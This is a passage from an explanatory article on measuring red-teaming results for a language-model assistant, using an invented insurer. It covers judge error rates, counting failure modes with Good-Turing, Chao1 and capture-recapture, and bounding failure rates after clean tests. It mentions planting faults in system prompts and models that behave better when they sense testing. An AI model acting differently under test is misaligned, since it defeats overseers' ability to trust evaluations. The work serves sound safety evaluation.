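| Judge: no success | 7 | 965 |

The judge agreed with Wan on 96.7% of the responses, but a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed on 95.4%. Wan found 48 successes, and the judge flagged 68, of which 41 were real. Two measures are more useful than agreement here. The judge's *sensitivity*, the share of real successes that it flags, is 41/48, or 85%. Its *precision*, the share of its flags that are real, is 41/68, or 60%.

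Another judge, a version of GPT-4o that rated harm from 1 to 5, missed 16 of Wan's successes and wrongly flagged 16 other responses. These errors cancelled out, so its total of 48 would have given the insurer the right failure rate, but a third of the cases on its list would have been wrong.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as success. A model asked for fake news may write an obvious joke, which follows the request but harms nobody. Wan counted fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm, but counted any response about weapons or hacking that offered steps towards the goal. The success rate also depends on the rating cutoff. It was 4.6% when the researchers counted responses that GPT-4o rated 3 or higher, and 1.3% when they counted only those rated 5.

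Other disagreements look like plain mistakes. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that Wan did not count, and 32 of them contained a refusal phrase. This made Llama-3 appear about twice as vulnerable as Llama-2, whereas Wan's labels showed little difference. Those labels come from one person, so they are a reference point that could also be wrong. The insurer also has to define what counts as a failure, and should decide whether "your claim will probably be approved" breaks the policy before anyone starts counting.

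False alarms matter more when failures are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 ordinary conversations contain a real failure (invented figures), and the insurer's judge makes errors at the same rates as the phrase-matching judge. It will flag about 9 real failures and 272 harmless conversations. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction that uses the judge's sensitivity $q_1$ and its *specificity* $q_0$, the share of harmless outputs that it passes. If the judge flags a share $\hat p$ of all outputs, the estimated true rate is

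$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

In this example $\hat p$ is 2.8%, and the formula recovers the true rate of 0.1%. But it needs a very accurate value for specificity. If the insurer used 97.0% instead of 97.3%, the estimated failure rate would be negative. Having people read the 281 flagged conversations is safer and would take about nine hours at two minutes each, though it would not find the failures the judge missed.

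An automated search makes the problem worse because it keeps every input whose response the judge flags, including those flagged by mistake. Evaluations often count an attack as successful if the judge flags one of many responses. If the judge wrongly flags 2.7% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it has a 94% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 100. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that correcting for the judge's precision moved one attack method from best to worst in a comparison. It recommends collecting several flagged responses for each test instead of stopping at the first.

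Reading the errors can also reveal a pattern that is easy to fix. For *SARSteer* (2025), people checked 500 of a judge's decisions and found 43 false alarms and 3 misses. In all 43 false alarms, the model had refused and then discussed the topic harmlessly. The insurer's judge might make the same mistake with "I can't tell you whether your claim is approved", so its instructions should include that sentence as an example of a pass.

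### How broad a mode should be

Suppose the insurer's search ends with 300 confirmed failure cases (again invented). One tester treats every false claim of earlier approval as a single mode, groups the other cases equally broadly, and gets 12 modes with an average of 25 cases each. A colleague separates the claims by whether the approval supposedly came from another employee, a manager, a letter, an earlier chat or the adjuster. Dividing every mode this finely gives 60 modes with an average of 5 cases each. Both testers read the transcripts correctly. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) explains why neither number is the one correct number of modes. Researchers choose the categories they count, and these only approximate underlying patterns that nobody can observe directly.

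A search also seems complete sooner when the modes are broad, because the tester stops seeing new ones sooner. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failures into 6 broad categories, 11 narrower ones and 26 narrower still. Random samples of 50 failures included all 6 and all 11, but only 81% of the 26. Samples of 500 included 95% of the 26, and samples of 2,000 included 99%. Any estimate of how many modes remain unfound therefore depends on how broad the modes are.

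Researchers who use clustering software still have to choose how to group failures. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) reports 16 clusters because that was the smallest number at which one type of task dominated each cluster. Huang and colleagues tried 25 settings of their clustering program on four models. If two failures shared a cluster under at least one setting, they shared one under 55% to 82% of the settings on average, depending on the model. Huang and colleagues call this largely stable, but for the model at 55%, many groupings depend on the settings.

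A judge that assigns cases to modes can introduce further errors. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) used one to classify the reasoning failures of twelve models in eleven languages. Half of the failures fit more than one category, so the categories did not separate the cases cleanly. The paper also traced some apparent reasoning failures to two translations that had lost an essential clause. The models had correctly solved the translated problems, but the reference answers were for the originals.

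How broad each mode should be depends on what the catalogue is for. *CritICL* (2026) used past failures to give a model relevant criticism and compared three levels of detail for grouping them. The middle level worked best, because broad categories lost useful information and very narrow ones contained too few examples. The insurer could put two cases in the same mode if the same fix stops both. For example, it might add a line to the system prompt saying that only the adjuster's record counts as an approval. If that stops every version of the claim except the one that cites a letter, that version should have its own entry. The insurer should test the fix on new wordings, since it may work only on the ones it was written for. It should also write down the grouping rule before counting modes, because otherwise a tester can make the catalogue look shorter by merging entries.

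## Estimating how many failure modes remain unfound

Once the insurer has sorted its failures into modes, it has to decide whether to keep searching. The number of modes that have turned up only once can help it decide. If many modes have appeared only once, there are probably others that by chance have not appeared at all. If almost every new failure repeats a mode the testers have already seen many times, the search has probably found most of what it can find.

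Ecologists have relied on this idea since the 1940s. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) describes how the naturalist Alexander Corbet, after two years of trapping butterflies in British Malaya, asked the statistician R.A. Fisher how many new species a second trip would yield. Alan Turing and I.J. Good worked out how to estimate the probability of an event that had never happened before while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher during the Second World War, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*.

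### The chance that the next failure is new

Suppose a larger search has given the insurer 400 failing transcripts in 60 modes. Of these modes, 22 appeared once and 10 appeared twice (all invented). Let $n$ be the number of transcripts and $f_1$ the number of modes seen once. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next failing transcript shows a new mode is

$$\frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{22}{400} = 5.5\%$$

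*Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* (Hsu, 2025) explains the formula by leaving out one observation at a time. The insurer can set aside one of its 400 transcripts and treat it as the next to arrive. Its failure mode is new only if none of the other 399 transcripts shows it, which means that the mode appeared exactly once. If the insurer does this with each transcript, 22 of them come out as new.

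Strictly, this describes a search that has collected 399 transcripts, but *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) shows that the resulting bias is at most $1/n$, or a quarter of a percentage point here. Chance is a larger source of error. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) shows that the mean squared error is about $0.61/n$ in the worst case, which for 400 transcripts means a typical error of about 4 percentage points. The error will often be smaller, but the insurer shouldn't read much into a difference like that between 5.5% and 4%.

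The 5.5% is a share of failing transcripts, not of all tests or of all failure modes. If the 400 failures came from 8,000 tests, the chance that the next test finds a new failure mode is $22/8{,}000$, or about 0.3%. The missing 5.5% could consist of a few modes or of hundreds of very rare ones.

### A minimum for the total number of modes

Estimating the number of missing modes also requires $f_2$, the number seen twice. Imagine that the rare modes are all equally rare, and that each appears $\lambda$ times on average in a search of this size. The usual probabilities for rare events (the Poisson distribution) then give $\lambda$ modes seen once for every mode not seen at all, and $\lambda/2$ seen twice for every mode seen once. Writing $f_0$ for the number of unseen modes,

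$$\frac{f_1}{f_0} = \lambda = \frac{2f_2}{f_1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f_0 = \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = \frac{22^2}{20} = 24.2$$

The *Chao1 estimate*, named after the statistician Anne Chao, adds this to the $S$ modes already found, with a small correction:

$$S + \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = 60 + \frac{399}{400}\times 24.2 \approx 84$$

The formula tends to underestimate the number of unseen modes when some modes are rarer than others. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applied the same formula to collections of music, therefore treats the estimate as a minimum. There are probably at least 84 modes, so the insurer has probably found at most about 71% of them.

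The insurer's modes clearly differ in rarity. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives $K(1-1/K)^n$ as the expected number of missed types if all $K$ types are equally common. With 84 equally common modes and 400 transcripts, we would expect to miss less than one mode and see about three modes exactly once, but 22 appeared once. The true total could therefore be well above 84.

Another formula, which *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) traces to Darroch and Ratcliff, divides the number of modes found by the estimated share of failures they account for. This gives $60/0.945$, or about 63 modes. It would be a good estimate if all modes were equally common, but some are more common than others, so it is probably too low.

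Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, give an example that shows how much harder it is to estimate the total number of outcomes than the unseen probability. They sorted a language model's 15 answers to one question about oil producers into six meanings, three of which appeared once and two twice. They assumed that the model could also give 21 other meanings, each with probability 1%. Good-Turing estimated the unseen probability at 20%, close to the true 21%. Chao's formula gives about two unseen meanings instead of 21.

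A few observations can also change the estimated total substantially. If the insurer's next three failing transcripts each repeated a different mode seen only once before, $f_1$ would fall to 19 and $f_2$ would rise to 13. The estimated total would drop from 84 to 74, although the testers would have learned very little.

### Comparing two teams' lists

A second approach, *capture-recapture*, comes from counting animals. Biologists catch, mark and release some fish, then later make a second catch and count how many are marked. Software engineers have used this method since 1992 to estimate how many defects inspectors have missed, as Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) recount in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*.

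In a separate invented exercise, one of the insurer's teams finds 40 modes and another finds 35, with 20 in common. The second team has found half of the first team's modes. If it finds half of all modes, its 35 imply a total of 70. This is the *Lincoln-Petersen estimate*, $n_1 n_2/m$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the lengths of the lists and $m$ is the overlap. Chapman's correction makes it more accurate for small counts and gives a finite answer even when nothing overlaps:

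$$\hat N = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1} - 1 = \frac{41 \times 36}{21} - 1 \approx 69$$

The two teams together know of $40 + 35 - 20 = 55$ modes, so about 14 remain. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), which compared two ways of flagging markets in a sample of 2,000, gives the usual variance:

$$\frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)(n_1-m)(n_2-m)}{(m+1)^2(m+2)}$$

For the insurer the variance is about 45.6, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 56 to 83 modes, so the teams may have missed anywhere from 1 to 28. The estimate is much less reliable when the overlap is small. If the teams had found only three modes in common, it would be 368, and with two it would be 491.

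### Deciding when to stop

Böhme (2018) brought these methods to automated software testing. *STADS* (short for "Software Testing and Analysis as Discovery of Species") treats each test input as an animal and each distinct behaviour of the program as a species. The article is about *fuzzing*, in which a tool feeds a program millions of automatically generated inputs. Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months of computing time.

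In one example, AFL tested software that reads JPEG images:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths through the program seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input finds a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for the next new path | about 1.5 minutes | about 15 minutes |
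| Estimated share of paths found | 78% | 98% |

Böhme suggests continuing at 12 hours and probably stopping at 24. Stopping after a long gap without a discovery works badly. At 12 hours AFL had found nothing new for 18 minutes, but at 24 hours it had found a new path 31 seconds earlier. An estimate based on the latest gap could change by a factor of 10,000 within seconds.

The estimated shares were less reliable than they look in the table. The total they imply fell from about 6,400 paths at 12 hours to about 5,200 at 24 hours, but AFL had found 5,392 after a week. It had therefore found at most about 95% of the paths at 24 hours. A tester could still reasonably have stopped then, because that decision depends mainly on how much more fuzzing the next discovery would take.

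For that decision, the insurer needs to know how many modes it will find next, which Eriksson distinguishes from how many exist. The *Good-Toulmin estimate* covers a further search that is $r$ times as long as the first:

$$r f_1 - r^2 f_2 + r^3 f_3 - \dots$$

For another 100 failing transcripts, $r = 0.25$ and the first two terms give $5.5 - 0.6$. The remaining terms are small, so the insurer can expect about five new modes. Reading 100 transcripts at two minutes each takes a little over three hours, which seems time well spent. The formula becomes unstable once the further search is longer than the first, and Eriksson notes that all methods need extra assumptions to predict very far ahead.

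The insurer could set a rule in advance, such as stopping when the next 100 failing transcripts are likely to contain fewer than one new mode. It might apply a stricter rule to modes that involve refunds or other customers' contracts. A search may never reach that point. *Knowing when to stop* (2025) reconstructed the growth since 1993 of Cantus, a catalogue of liturgical chants, and found that newly catalogued material was still adding distinct chants at a nearly constant rate.

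Reaching that point may also mean only that one search method has stopped finding new failures. *X-AgentRed* (2026) compared three automated methods on the same four agents, and they found 192, 105 and 27 harmful scenarios. A tester who used only the weakest method might have stopped finding anything new and concluded that few failures remained. As Böhme points out, the estimates cover only the inputs that the testing tool can generate. When discoveries stop, the insurer should try a different kind of search before it ends testing.

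### Errors that make a list look too complete

Several common features of red teaming lower the estimated total. One is that search programs often make variants of failures they have already found. A mode that would have appeared once then appears ten times, so $f_1$, the number of modes seen exactly once, falls and the search looks more thorough than it was. Eriksson describes the same problem with butterflies. Members of a species cluster together, so treating each day's catch as independent is more plausible than treating each butterfly as independent.

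The insurer could do the same by counting the seeds that led to each mode instead of the transcripts. Suppose the 400 transcripts grew from 80 seeds, with 31 modes arising from one seed each and 9 from two (these figures are also invented). The same formula then gives about 113 modes instead of 84. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) propose this kind of recount as a check in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, because a reliable estimate should not depend much on the unit counted. They plan to run it on 32 real programs and to test 12 estimators on artificial programs whose true totals are known, but their paper reports no results yet.

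Adaptive searches can also bias the estimates, because they use earlier results to choose the next test, while the formulas assume that each mode's chance of appearing stays roughly fixed. *CART* (2026) found a higher failure rate with adaptive search than with replayed benchmark prompts for every model it tested, so early and late results can come from very different mixes of failure modes. Böhme found that AFL's estimates improved over time despite this bias, but AFL runs millions of tests. Even for AFL, the forecast ten minutes into one run was that it would reach 71.7% of the program's statements by minute 15, but it reached 83.3% because it had entered a new part of the program.

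If both teams start from the same seeds and use the same model to write attacks, they'll find many of the same modes and miss many of the same ones, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose the insurer's teams had 28 modes in common instead of 20. Together they would know of 47 modes, and Chapman's formula would put the total at 50, so the list would look nearly complete. Using different models may not help much. In Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged the same items, and their errors were so similar that the panel was worth only about two independent votes. Models that write attacks may also miss the same modes, although Kohli didn't test that.

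Even fully independent teams will underestimate the total if some failure modes are much easier to find than others. Suppose the assistant has 150 modes, and each team has a 70% chance of finding each of 50 easy ones and a 5% chance of finding each of 100 hard ones. On average, each team finds 40 modes, and about 25 are on both lists. Chapman's formula then gives a total of about 64, fewer than half the real number, because the overlap consists almost entirely of easy modes.

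None of these estimates covers an attacker who searches better than the testers did. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the Good-Turing estimate to attackers whose resources and tools are no better than the tester's. An attacker who reads the insurer's refund rules and spends a month on invoices samples from a different set of inputs, and may find a failure mode that the insurer's search would almost never produce.

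### Errors that make a list look too short

False alarms raise the estimate. If the judge wrongly flags an odd but harmless transcript, that transcript will probably get its own mode, which adds to $f_1$. If 5 of the insurer's 22 single-transcript modes were false alarms, removing them would lower the estimated total from 84 to 69. Someone should therefore read every transcript whose mode appeared only once, which would take less than an hour here.

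False alarms also inflate an estimate made by comparing two lists, because a second team is unlikely to find a failure that isn't real. Takamatsu and colleagues measured this effect on a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, where compiled files gave the true number of links between its parts. They compared that complete list with links found by searching the text. One text search had a precision of 82% and gave an estimated total 1.22 times the true number. Another had a precision of 87% and gave a total 1.14 times the true number. When one list is complete and correct, the inflation factor is one divided by the precision of the other. Ecologists have the same problem when errors in genetic samples create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again.

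Teams that divide up the work also inflate the estimated total. If one team tests in English and the other in Spanish, they may have few failure modes in common even if they have found nearly all of them between them. They may also describe the same mode in different words and not notice the match.

The way testers group failures can move every figure in either direction. Here are three groupings of the same 400 transcripts (all invented):

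| Grouping | Modes found | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance that the next failure is new | Chao1 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 12 |
| Middle | 60 | 22 | 10 | 5.5% | 84 |
| Fine | 120 | 70 | 25 | 17.5% | 218 |

The insurer seems to have found all of the failure modes when they are grouped broadly, but little more than half when they are grouped finely. Readers can't interpret the estimate without knowing the grouping rule, so reports should always give the two together.

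### Evidence from agent logs and language models

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) is the most thorough recent test of capture-recapture in AI, though it concerns unrecorded actions rather than failure modes. It tested whether an auditor could count the actions missing from all of an AI agent's logs. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions, repeatedly shut down the software that delivered the logs, and checked the estimates against a separate complete record. Each estimate combined two kinds of log with a record of what the agents had changed by the end.

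The 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had planned 300 runs but excluded 23 because of technical faults. If all 23 count as failures, the result no longer clearly meets the study's 90% target. Without the record of final changes, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, because one outage removed the same actions from both logs.

Theodoro concludes that the method needs six conditions to hold. The middle column gives the share of intervals that contained the true number when a condition did not hold. Several of these figures come from simulated losses that Theodoro analysed after the planned tests. The last column is a rough translation to the insurer's search.

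| Condition | Intervals that contained the truth | Equivalent in a search for failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| There is no complete counter to read instead | not applicable | Nobody has a full list of modes |
| Records of the same action match exactly | 40% in one environment | The teams agree on which failures are the same mode |
| At least two logs itemise every route an action can take, and no log loses a whole batch together | 76% when no log itemised one tool | Both teams can reach every kind of input |
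| One record is of a different kind | 4% | One list comes from another source, such as complaints |
| That record shows the actions the logs lost as often as it shows the others | 19% | Complaints reveal the modes that testers miss as often as the modes they find |
| The interval allows for losses in blocks | 56% | The margin of error allows for modes found in batches |

The fifth condition would be hard for the insurer to meet. Customers will complain when the assistant wrongly tells them that a claim is approved, but few will complain about a refund they did not deserve. The estimate would not show this difference in reporting. Theodoro found that intervals could be narrow and wrong, and that only a review of how the records were produced could show whether the conditions held.

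Theodoro also cites a 2026 project by Parit Kansal that used capture-recapture, with language models as judges, to estimate the number of wrong labels in data. Its intervals were valid but so wide that they were no more useful than a count of the errors found. Daishiro Hirashima's *VSAT* (2026), which Theodoro cites too, estimates how complete a security audit is by comparing several passes with different aims. In VSAT, language models audit web applications and are not themselves audited, so it is not a direct precedent for the insurer.

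No published study seems to apply any of these estimates to a catalogue of a language model's failure modes. The nearest work concerns what models know or say. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) examines how many theorems models know, and McCabe and Huang use unseen meanings to help detect wrong answers. Red-teaming studies usually measure only what they found. Wei and colleagues, for example, report six measures, including novelty and discoveries per unit of time, but none estimates how many failure modes remain unfound.

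The insurer can check how well its testers search by planting failures. Without telling the testers, it could add 20 faults to a test copy of the system prompt, such as an instruction to announce an approval whenever a customer mentions a boat. Takamatsu and colleagues describe a similar test of software inspection, in which researchers put 15 to 29 known defects into each of four documents. If the insurer's testers find 12 of the 20 faults, their search catches about 60% of failures like those. The share for real failure modes is probably lower, because people can only plant the kinds of faults they have thought of.

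## What a test with no failures proves

To bound the model's failure rate, the insurer has to count failures instead of sorting them into modes. Suppose it runs 3,000 test conversations (an invented figure, like all the insurer's figures below) and finds no failures, the result it most hopes for. Assume for now the most favourable conditions, in which the conversations are independent and the insurer drew them at random from the same mix that real customers produce.

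### The upper bound

If the assistant fails in a share $p$ of conversations, the chance that $n$ independent conversations all pass is $(1-p)^n$. At a failure rate of 1%, 3,000 passes in a row would be practically impossible. At 0.01%, they would happen about three times in four. The usual upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

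For 3,000 conversations this gives 0.0998%. Taking logarithms gives a simpler approximation, $p \approx 3/n$, because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. This is called the *rule of three*. Here it gives 0.1%, so at 1,000,000 conversations a month the test cannot rule out 1,000 failures a month, though the true number may be far lower or even zero.

The 95% describes the procedure. If the true rate were above 0.1%, fewer than one test run in twenty would have no failures. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.1%. To state such a probability, the insurer must first assume how plausible each rate is. If it assumes that every rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible before testing, the 95% limit is $1 - 0.05^{1/(n+1)}$, which is almost the same number.

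The error bar that most evaluations report doesn't work when a test finds no failures. It extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate $\hat p$, and the standard error, $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, is zero when $\hat p$ is zero. The insurer would be reporting a failure rate of 0% with no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against using this formula, which relies on the central limit theorem, for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. Even across simulated 100-question tests with many different scores, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time on average.

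The bound also assumes that the insurer ran the test only once. Suppose the testers find a failure, adjust the system prompt, run 3,000 fresh conversations, and repeat until a run has no failures. If the adjustments have no effect and the true failure rate stays at 0.1%, each run still has a 5% chance of showing no failures, and ten runs have a 40% chance of including at least one such run. The insurer should therefore report the earlier runs too.

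Doctors face the same problem when a drug trial records no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how many patients the trial followed, for how long, and how thoroughly the researchers looked. For the insurer, thoroughness depends on the judge. A clean run limits only the failures the judge can catch, so if it catches 85% of failures, the bound on all failures rises from 0.1% to about 0.12%. If the judge never recognises some kind of failure, such as a hint of approval in Vietnamese, the clean run sets no limit on that kind. People would also have to read the judge's false alarms before the insurer could call the result clean.

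### Similar conversations count for less

Testers rarely write 3,000 unrelated conversations. More likely they write 300 and have a model reword each one ten ways. If the assistant handles one version correctly, it will probably handle the other nine, so they add less than nine new tests' worth of evidence. The standard correction divides the number of tests by the *design effect*, $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the size of each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.1,

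$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3{,}000}{1 + 9 \times 0.1} = \frac{3{,}000}{1.9} \approx 1{,}580$$

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each group has its own failure rate and those rates follow a beta distribution. With the same correlation, this model gives the insurer an upper bound of about 0.14%, or 1,400 failures a month. Putting 1,580 into the formula for the upper bound would give 0.19%, but Kaur advises against this because the design effect describes how much an average varies and the exact bound needs a whole number of independent trials. By either method, the original 0.1% was too optimistic. If versions of the same conversation always passed or failed together, the insurer would in effect have only 300 tests, and the bound would be 1%.

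A run with no failures can't be used to estimate the correlation $\rho$, because the results don't vary. The insurer has to take the figure from earlier runs that did include failures, or assume a high one to be safe. The correlation of 0.1 may well be too low. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect of correlation on a maths test with 2,500 questions, made up of 250 problems in ten versions each, mostly translations. Allowing for the grouping made the standard error 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 answers carried as much information as about 700 independent ones. Miller measured correct answers, which are common, and rare policy failures may cluster more or less than those do.

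Sampling the same input repeatedly creates the same problem. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) used 9,000 generations per model, but from only 90 prompts. If a test like that found no failures, it would bound the average failure rate for those 90 prompts at 0.03%. For prompts outside the set, the bound might be little tighter than the 3.3% that 90 tests would give.

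A published result may not make clear what was counted. Kaur discusses Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports a harmful response on four of 328 held-out prompts. Counted by prompt, the failure rate is between 0.33% and 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Users receive responses, so the failure rate per response is the one that matters, and it can't be calculated because the card does not give the number of harmful responses.

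### How far a clean result should shift belief

Often the insurer has a narrower question than how high the rate could be. It may want to know, for example, whether a new system prompt has really halved the failure rate. Kaur measures what a clean result contributes to such a question with a *likelihood ratio*. Let $p_u$ be the higher of two possible failure rates and $rp_u$ the lower, with $r = 0.5$ for a halving. The ratio compares the chance of a clean run at the higher rate with its chance at the lower one:

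$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-rp_u}\right)^n$$

Multiplying the odds on the higher rate by $\Lambda_0$ gives the odds after a clean run, so a ratio near 1 means the tester has learned almost nothing. Kaur's main example has 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, so a tester who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to about 44%. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, that probability would fall to about 7%. If the insurer's 3,000 conversations really are independent, the ratio for rates of 0.1% and 0.05% is 0.22, which lowers the probability from 50% to 18%.

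To reach a chosen ratio $\tau$, a clean test needs about

$$n \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{p_u(1-r)}$$

prompts. Halving the odds takes 138 prompts at a rate of 1%, 1,386 at 0.1% and 13,862 at 0.01%. Turning this round gives Kaur's boundary. If nobody can afford more than $N_{\max}$ tests, then for any rate below

$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{N_{\max}(1-r)}$$

no affordable clean run reaches the chosen ratio. With a limit of 100,000 tests and a target of halving the odds, the boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000. At that rate the insurer would still have 14 failures a month, and if each one exposed another customer's contract, it would very much want to know.

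Kaur calls the result for rates below the boundary an impossibility theorem, but it depends on choices that a deployer may make differently. A program can run and judge more than 100,000 conversations, and with a million the boundary would fall to 1.4 in a million. The result also depends on the assumed improvement, since confirming a 10% reduction takes about five times as many tests as confirming a halving. Whatever the deployer chooses, a failure that is ten times rarer needs ten times as many clean tests. Some methods try to forecast failures too rare for a test to show, but they need further assumptions.

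Kaur also asks when a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean run. One failure in $n$ tests has the likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda_1 = \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-rp_u}\right)^{n-1}$$

The table gives both ratios for 520 prompts, with the lower failure rate always half the higher. A ratio below 1 favours the lower rate, and a ratio above 1 favours the higher.

| Higher failure rate | Ratio after no failures | Ratio after one failure |
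|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 1.99 |

A clean run and a single failure carry equal weight at a rate of about 0.13%. Below that, the single failure counts for more because it nearly doubles the odds on the higher rate, while a clean run barely changes them. Above it, the clean run counts for more, and Kaur uses this to argue that critics of safety benchmarks have gone too far. In the top two rows, however, even the single failure favours the lower rate. A model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five of the 520 prompts, and one that fails 0.5% of the time should fail two or three, so one failure fits the lower rate better. The clean run outweighs the failure in those rows partly because both results favour the lower rate.

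All of this is about failure rates. If one tester gets the assistant to open a stranger's contract and a colleague repeats it, the insurer knows that the failure is possible, whatever its rate. A test with no failures, however long, can't prove that the failure is impossible.

Comparing two models is harder than bounding one model's failure rate, because chance affects both results. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. None of the eight public test suites Kaur examined is that large. A tester using AdvBench would detect the drop less than a quarter of the time.

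### When the tester adapts

An expert sends the assistant 100 messages trying to get an undeserved refund, and none succeeds. The rule of three, which would put the failure rate below 3%, does not apply because the expert chose each message in light of the last reply, so the messages are neither independent nor alike. The outcome of all 100 might have depended on a single factor, such as a clever opening or a mistaken idea about how the assistant works. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different person or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first. Similarly, if an adaptive program such as ProbeLLM sends 3,000 queries without finding a failure, the whole run counts as one trial without a failure.

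One trial can still be worth a great deal. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a campaign breaks an unsafe model and $q_0$ the chance that it breaks an acceptable one. When a campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}$$

In Kaur's invented example, a good team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. The team is therefore $0.1/0.9$, or 0.11, times as likely to fail to break an unsafe model as an acceptable one. If it fails, someone who began with even odds should put the probability that the model is unsafe at 10%. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to give equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

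Now suppose a second team breaks 90% of both unsafe and acceptable models. The ratio is $0.1/0.1 = 1$, so its failure to break a model is no evidence of which kind the model is. If a third team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns in a row are slightly weaker evidence than one by the first team. A method's *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that work, does not reveal this difference, because all three teams would report 90% against an unsafe model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, go further and argue that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, are based on comparing success rates that measure different things.

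The insurer can estimate $q_1$ by having its testers attack a test copy with planted faults. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build models with known flaws for this kind of check but almost never report how often their testers break them. Estimating $q_0$ is harder because it requires a version of the assistant that the insurer already has good reason to consider acceptable. If the insurer knows only that $q_0$ is at most 30%, it can use 30% and get a cautious answer. If the model behaves better when it can tell that it is being tested, the planted faults might be easier to find than the real ones, and a failed campaign would then be weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

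### From the test to real traffic

So far the test conversations have come from the same mix as the real ones, which is seldom true. Let $T(x)$ be an input's share of the test, just as $D(x)$ is its share of real traffic. A clean test puts a bound on

$$\mu_T = \sum_x T(x)\,p(x)$$

but the insurer cares about the same sum with $D(x)$ in place of $T(x)$. Suppose 2% of real conversations are about pet insurance and the testers wrote none. The assistant could announce an approval in every one of them, 20,000 times a month, and the test would still be clean. More tests from the same mix wouldn't help. Kaur makes the point in general form: failures may all lie in a region that the test almost never reaches and that real traffic almost always does, so without some assumption linking the two, a clean test places no limit on failures in deployment.

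One such assumption is that no input is more than $c$ times as common in real traffic as in the test. Then the real failure rate is at most $c$ times the test rate. With $c = 5$, the insurer's bound of 0.1% becomes 0.5%. If 2% of traffic has no counterpart in the test, the bound cannot fall below 2%. The insurer can use its logs to compare the shares of topics and languages in real traffic with those in the test, but the model's behavior may depend on other differences between inputs.

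Kaur compared the prompts in two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur measured similarity in two ways, using word frequencies and embeddings. Benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another (0.18 and 0.19) as to the real messages (0.057 and 0.055). On other measures of distance, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real messages, so a model that passes both has been tested on two different populations.

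A list of harmful requests would not be expected to resemble ordinary chat, and Kaur is clear that little follows from the difference. The real messages come from ordinary users, so the benchmarks could be very unlike them and still be close to what attackers send, as their designers intended. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none. For the insurer, though, ordinary users are the people most likely to hear by chance that a claim is approved, and a test on AdvBench with no failures is almost no evidence about how the model will respond to them.

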